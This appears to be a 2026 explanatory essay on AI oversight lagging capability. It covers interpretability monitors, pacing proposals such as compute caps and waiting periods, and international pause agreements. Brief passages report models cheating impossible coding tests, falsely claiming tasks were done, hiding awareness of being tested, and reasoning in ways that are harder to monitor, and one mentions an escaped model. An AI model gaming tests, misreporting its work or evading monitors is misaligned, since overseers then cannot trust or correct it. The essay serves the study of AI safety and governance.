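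Bowkis and colleagues worry that an AI doing research that nobody can score could mislead people without scheming. For example, someone has to judge how much a model's honesty in a laboratory test reveals about its conduct once it controls real systems. If people are systematically wrong about such questions, training the AI to win their approval removes only the mistakes they notice. Models already misreport their work on hard tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples.

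Combining many studies may not help if they share a flaw. Suppose that five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly finding that a model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If they are wrong only when an assumption they all share is wrong, the chance is 10%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to make the same mistake, since they share weights and training.

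Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could train AI on tasks that people can check and learn to predict when good performance carries over to harder tasks. Or they could use scalable oversight, which includes methods for splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Neither approach is finished, so we don't yet know whether AI help can scale oversight.

### What interpretability has delivered

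Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, which could in principle reveal a hidden objective even if the model behaves perfectly in tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

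One method for translating a model's internal numbers into words uses two copies of the model. The first copy learns to describe the numbers, and the second learns to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the descriptions have to contain information about the numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used this method in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, as they report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They found cases in which the model's internal numbers represented the situation as a test, but its output did not mention this. Training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so they checked these findings with other methods.

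They also applied the method to two smaller Claude models, including one from an earlier generation. Only the method carries over from one model to the next, because researchers have to train a new pair for each model they study.

Meanwhile, older ways of monitoring models are getting weaker. Developers often look for trouble by reading a model's written reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Behavioural tests have a similar problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic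 gives little idea of how this changed the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore have to replace weakening tools as well as invent ones for new problems.

### One failure beyond recovery

Scientists usually correct their mistakes by continuing to do science. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, and the long delay did no lasting harm. But if alignment researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful model is safe, the developer may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

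This makes the average lag a poor guide to safety. Suppose that a failure becomes irreversible when the gap between capability and oversight exceeds 10 units. One developer has a gap of 2 for 19 generations of models and a gap of 30 for one. Another always has a gap of 8. The first developer has the smaller average gap, 3.4 against 8, but causes the catastrophe. In the lag equation, an institution gradually closes a gap that has suddenly widened, but it cannot do so if the failure has removed people's ability to respond. Li and colleagues call this an "absorbing catastrophe", a state that a society can enter but never leave.

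People can recover from most failures. The world recovered from the break-in at Hugging Face, and people could survive far worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes severe disasters from three permanent outcomes: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence with no realistic way to regain it. Evidence that AI could cause a disaster does not show that it could cause any of these, because that would also require explaining why every attempt to intervene or recover would fail. Backups, independent institutions and ways of running essential services without AI are worth keeping because they make recovery more likely. But nobody knows how wide a gap people could recover from, and there is no safe way to test it.

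The risk also accumulates. If each generation of models has an independent probability p of causing an irreversible failure, the probability of at least one such failure in n generations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each model has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure is 33% after 20 generations, which would take five years at one generation every three months. If developers only keep the risk per model constant, a failure becomes almost certain in the long run. But if the risk starts at 2% and halves with each generation, the total stays below 4% however many generations follow. Iterative alignment can therefore remain safe indefinitely if each model is sufficiently safer than the last.

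## Slowing the change or speeding up the response

Society can keep up better if demand grows more slowly or if institutions respond faster. The two remedies are interchangeable in the lag equation, but in practice they involve different people and obstacles. By late 2026 the AI companies were arguing mostly about slowing the growth in demand.

### Calls for a slower frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow down, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. Dean W. Ball, one of the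 signatories, wrote in a post quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate still much faster than today's. A slowdown to that rate would do little to help a legislature that already cannot keep up.

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, companies admit embedded evaluators, who can check whether a company keeps its other promises. In the second, AI companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that parts of this second step are legally difficult and need government support. In the third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify compliance.

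In November Anthropic unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Anthropic also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days and lets an agency lengthen it. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their successors, generation after generation, without human understanding. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

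### Why six weeks may delay AI by three days

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial cost Anthropic could face, but the effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days, which the group considers a slight underestimate. The simulated company postpones one pretraining run while the rest of its research continues, so it returns to training with better methods.

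A simpler calculation, separate from the group's model, shows how a delay can shrink this much. Suppose that capability depends on all the training done so far, and that the effective training added each year grows k-fold annually. If training stops for w years while chips and methods keep improving, a milestone that was due t years after the start of the pause arrives late by

delay = ln(1 + (k^w − 1)/k^t) / ln k

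The computing power in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Combined with Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gain in algorithms, this makes k = 27. For a pause of 42 days:

| When the milestone was due | Delay |
|---|---|
| Just after the pause began | 42 days |
| 3 months later | 20 days |
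| 6 months later | 9 days |
| 1 year later | 2 days |

The missed training soon becomes a tiny fraction of the total. The true delay is probably longer, because this calculation leaves out the help a stronger model would have given researchers. The delay may also be more useful than it looks from these figures. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, that protection will last after the effect on capabilities has faded.

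### A pause and a lower growth rate

A complete pause in AI progress would do more than a pause in pretraining, but it is still a level intervention if growth then resumes at its old rate. An institution with a three-year response time meets 32% of demand when demand doubles every year. For this institution, the table compares a total one-year pause with a permanent halving of the growth rate, which makes demand double every two years.

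| Time since the measure began | Share met after a one-year pause | Share met with growth halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 52% | 41% |
| 2 years | 39% | 45% |
| 3 years | 35% | 47% |
| Long run | 32% | 49% |

The pause works faster, and demand stays a year behind where it would have been. But the institution soon falls back to meeting the same share of demand. A pause makes most sense when somebody has a particular job to finish, such as securing a data centre or setting up a regulator. The AI Futures Project proposes one for this reason. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a mandatory pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce measures that let training continue more slowly.

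Some evidence suggests that slower growth in computing power would slow the growth of capability. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of time horizons. A test on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, found the roughly straight-line relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon that the model predicts.

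Some slowing may happen anyway. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's stock of chips adds a year to the time needed to plan and build the next expansion. If a tenfold increase used to take two years, it would take three, and yearly growth would fall from 3.2-fold to 2.2-fold. Companies could hide the slowdown for a year or two by putting a larger share of their chips into training.

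### Limits on inputs, safety and speed

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) divides deliberate pacing methods into input limits, safety gates and speed limits, and thinks sustainable pacing would combine all three in sequence.

An input limit restricts the resources a company may use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips, classify it and publish audited totals. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress driven by AI research, by about a year. They doubt that this would be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable system.

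The auditor would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Companies could try to disguise such work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost every other restriction has the same weakness, because a company could use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

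Safety gates stop development until a company shows that its model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that these gates may slow progress only when models are already close to being dangerous. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so assessors under commercial pressure might approve a weak argument.

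Speed limits are meant to slow AI progress itself. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider this worthwhile but think other methods are better. A developer could game the measure, and Pachocki acknowledged that it misses gains made after pretraining and is hard to compare across companies.

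Amodei's waiting period is another kind of speed limit. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how it could work. The developer sends an auditor a fingerprint of the model's weights, and staff may use that version only for safety tests until a set number of days has passed. Training can continue in the meantime.

A fixed wait has a stronger effect when progress is faster. If capability doubles every four months, a two-month wait leaves researchers using AI systems about 1.4 times weaker than the newest ones. If capability doubles every month, the systems they use are four times weaker. The wait therefore slows the feedback loop, but only mildly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

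| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research; 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
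| 60–90-day wait | 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their agreement with Lifland is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the distributions around the median estimates for waiting periods are wide. Still, the differences between measures are large. Amodei hopes pacing will give alignment research an extra year or two, but the proposed waiting period would provide less than half a year.

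Lifland expects the necessary work to take many years, and he notes that the American lead over China is much shorter. He therefore thinks that making the risk very small probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

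### A limit of 0.2 orders of magnitude a year

An early proposal, from 2023, was to match the growth of AI to society's response time. It estimated that society needs 5 to 10 years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT. It called for the computing power used for training to grow by at most 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a figure from Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so computing power could grow by a factor of 10^0.2 each year, which is a 58% increase, and double every 18 months. Under this limit, GPT-4 would have come out in 2029 instead of 2023.

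The lag equation can test whether the two numbers fit together. If demand on society grows in proportion to computing power, the limit is far too loose, because demand would still grow at a continuous rate of 0.46 a year. At that rate, an institution with a five-year response time would meet 30% of demand, and one with a ten-year response time would meet 18%. To meet 80%, the first would need demand to double no faster than every 14 years, and the second no faster than every 28.

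But each tenfold increase in computing power might instead add a fixed amount of demand. The gap would then settle at 0.2 × 5 = 1 order of magnitude, or 2 with the longer response time, so society would be ready for models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power of the latest ones. The larger gap is about the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and some institutions might tolerate it. Nobody has measured which assumption is more accurate.

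The limit also doesn't cover better algorithms. Under the limit, effective computing power would still grow 9.5-fold a year if algorithms improve as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, or threefold at Patel and Han's rate. If raw computing power would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, the limit would cut the growth rate of effective computing power by between a third and a half.

The response time of 5 to 10 years is an intuition based on how long students spend at university, how often people change jobs and how long large government projects take. These don't show how long an institution takes to adapt. A university, for example, can change its exams before a single class has graduated. And people can adapt to several models at once, since a company that starts using AI this year can go straight to the newest model. The proposal also assumed that faster progress brings no economic benefit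 until society has adjusted, but a programmer can benefit from a better model within weeks.

### When faster growth justifies slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that, under some conditions, society should adopt a technology later if it improves faster, contrary to what people usually assume.

In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to switch back. In a simple version, a planner should adopt it in a sector when

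Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the outputs of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which such a disaster would strike, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. The bracket is the present value of being stuck, where δ is the damage per unit of the new technology's output and ρ is the discount rate.

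Suppose the new technology produces 2 units and the old one 1, so switching gains 1 unit this year. Let μ = 10%, λ = 5%, η = 50%, δ = 3, ρ = 4% and g_O = 2%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, the expected loss is 0.84 units and the sector should switch. If it improves by 3.5% a year, the expected loss is 2.1 units and the sector should wait. The damage would grow with the technology's power, and the sector could not escape it. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little when growth is fast, because most of the benefits lie in the future.

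The result applies only when damages are large, proportional to the technology's productivity and sometimes irreversible. It gives no reason to delay a chatbot that offers slightly worse customer service, for example, because the chatbot is easy to replace. The result also holds the current state of the technology fixed. Over short periods, faster growth can justify earlier adoption because the new technology becomes useful sooner.

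In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether the technology is dangerous by waiting, however few sectors use it. With their example values, 16 years without a disaster would lower the probability of one from 20% to 10%. Supporters of iterative deployment would reply that people learn about AI mainly by using it. If so, restricting adoption would also slow the learning that is supposed to justify the restrictions. Because the model is about adoption, it supports keeping AI out of the riskiest sectors more directly than it supports slower training.

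### Rivals and the shrinking life of agreements

A country that slows down alone may fall behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese company's speed with a fraction of its own chips. Even without that advantage, slowing down might do little harm, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

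This argument depends on export controls and security. A lead in chips is less useful if a rival can steal the finished model. But Lifland and colleagues point out that a slower American frontier also gives Chinese companies less to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it gets fewer ideas from the leader as the gap closes.

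In Gan's model, the effect of a slowdown depends on its form. Waiting periods and monthly risk limits slow the leader most in the late stages, when AI is very capable and a racing follower can catch up. If only one country adopts them, they lower the risk from that country's AI but raise the global risk. Reserving computing power for other uses spreads the delay more evenly.

Both countries can gain from pausing together, as long as each could respond in time if the other cheated. Gan shows that this becomes harder as the pause goes on, because companies keep installing chips. The capability gap stays the same, but a country that secretly restarts its research can cross it faster. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. The other country then has less time to detect the violation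 and respond, so inspections have to be more intensive. Once inspections cost more than a country gains from the agreement, cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

| Version of the example | How long voluntary cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation fails from the start |

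The AI Futures Project's long-term plan includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of these. The model's figures are illustrative and depend on assumed values for each country's gains, which nobody has measured. But in general, an agreement that restricts training while letting both sides accumulate chips becomes harder to enforce every month. In the model, the response window would stop shrinking if both countries also stopped adding computing power, though that would be more expensive and harder to agree on.

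### Lost benefits and stored progress

Slower progress also delays the good that AI can do. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If that forecast is right, a year's delay would lead to many more deaths.

Some methods of slowing frontier AI development would reduce this loss by making existing AI more available. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving computing power away from capabilities research raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Doctors could use current models more, though they would wait longer for discoveries that need better ones. The loss must also be weighed against the possibility of an irreversible failure, which would eliminate the later benefits too.

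Another objection is that progress builds up during a pause and then arrives all at once. Suppose companies stop training frontier models for a year but keep buying chips and improving algorithms at the rates above. Their first training run after the pause could use 27 times as much effective computing power as their last one before it. Institutions would then face an unusually large jump after a year of little change.

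*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes limits on all the computing power that companies use for research, which would slow the discovery of algorithms as well. Companies would face a hard cap, a progressive tax on computing power used below it, and a separate limit on individual training runs. Regulators would adjust these as evidence arrived. The aim is to spend more time at the levels of capability where preparation is most useful. Halving the speed of progress once AI reaches those levels would double the time available there, whereas a year's pause beforehand would add no time at those levels.

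### What AI can speed up in institutions

Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, AI models went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Four years is one American presidential term. Institutions might come closer to matching that pace by using AI themselves.

Agencies could use AI to summarise public comments, compare a draft rule with existing law and write the first version of a technical standard. Late standards helped to postpone the EU's duties for high-risk AI, so drafting them faster could save significant time. But there is little evidence yet on how much faster an agency can complete an entire rule with AI. Companies and campaigners can also use AI to send more comments, and officials still have to choose between conflicting interests.

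Monitoring has sped up more clearly. OpenAI's systems, for example, flagged its second escaped model within 15 minutes. Continuous monitoring would also help regulators who now rely on periodic reports. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% between quarterly reports. In cyber defence, AI has made it much quicker to find flaws and quicker to write fixes, but hospitals still have to install those fixes.

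In a report for Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain why such gains will be uneven. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, but people will still need time to think, talk and learn. They compare this to a century of ordinary progress in which everybody is awake for only 100 minutes a day. If the Cuban Missile Crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

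| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Reading reports and running simulations | Waiting for harms that appear slowly |
| Drafting | Writing rules and checking them against existing law | Choosing between conflicting interests |
| Code | Finding flaws and writing fixes | Testing and installing them on old equipment |
| Consent | Explaining proposals and suggesting compromises | Debate, bargaining and changes of mind |
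| Elections | Almost nothing | Fixed terms of office |
| Construction | Designs and permit applications | Materials, workers and electricity |
| Trust | Audits of past decisions | Building a long enough record |

### How slow steps limit the total

Suppose that a response takes 36 months. Analysis, drafting and coding take 12 of them, while consent, hiring and construction take 24. If AI makes the first group s times as fast,

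total response time = 24 + 12/s months

The last column uses the lag equation, with demand that doubles every year.

| Speed of analysis, drafting and coding | Total response time | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 36 months | 32% |
| Twice as fast | 30 months | 37% |
| Ten times as fast | 25.2 months | 41% |
| Instant | 24 months | 42% |

Even instant analysis and drafting would shorten the response by only a third. The improvement could also disappear if the same AI sped up AI research. With a response time of 25.2 months, the share falls back to 31% if demand starts to double every eight months, which would leave people slightly further behind than before, despite much faster government offices.

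Trust in AI tools is especially hard to build quickly when the tools keep changing. To be 95% confident that an AI system makes serious errors in fewer than 1% of cases, an agency needs to check about 300 decisions in a row without finding a serious error. At 50 decisions a month, this takes six months, and the supplier may have replaced the system by then. The agency could test a new version much faster on old cases, but those may not contain the problems that the latest AI systems cause.

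Governments can shorten some slow steps by calling an emergency session or cutting a consultation, but they then lose some of the scrutiny and public consent that those steps provide.

### Preparation before the rush

Slow steps do less harm if people finish them before a danger arrives. In the 36-month example, suppose a government obtains consent, hires its staff and builds its facilities in advance. If AI also makes the remaining 12 months of work ten times as fast, the response after a warning takes 1.2 months. For example, a legislature could authorise an agency to limit research computing power under specified conditions, then let it build and test the monitoring system before anybody needs it.

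MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some preparations cannot wait for superintelligent AI to do them. For example, agreements to share power are much easier to make before one group has most of it. They recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and making it more likely that the people who control advanced AI are competent and accountable. They also say governments should remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using AI, build tools for collective decisions, and start designing institutions for new subjects such as the rights of digital minds. Explaining the issues to decision-makers early would save time later.

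Like any plan based on a forecast, preparation may address the wrong danger. *Should we pace AI self improvement* therefore recommends low-regret measures, which would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. Verified records of how companies use their chips could qualify, because a government could use them for several kinds of limit or for none. Lifland and colleagues believe that the US government could already order companies to slow down with little setup, but that preparation would make the order more effective and less costly.

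Altman has said OpenAI aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. If a government began preparing in December 2026 and the slow steps took 24 months, it would finish about nine months after OpenAI's target date. Faster drafting would not help, because the slow steps determine how long preparation takes. The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect from a cap on research computing power would give the government enough time, if their estimate is right and the cap begins on time.
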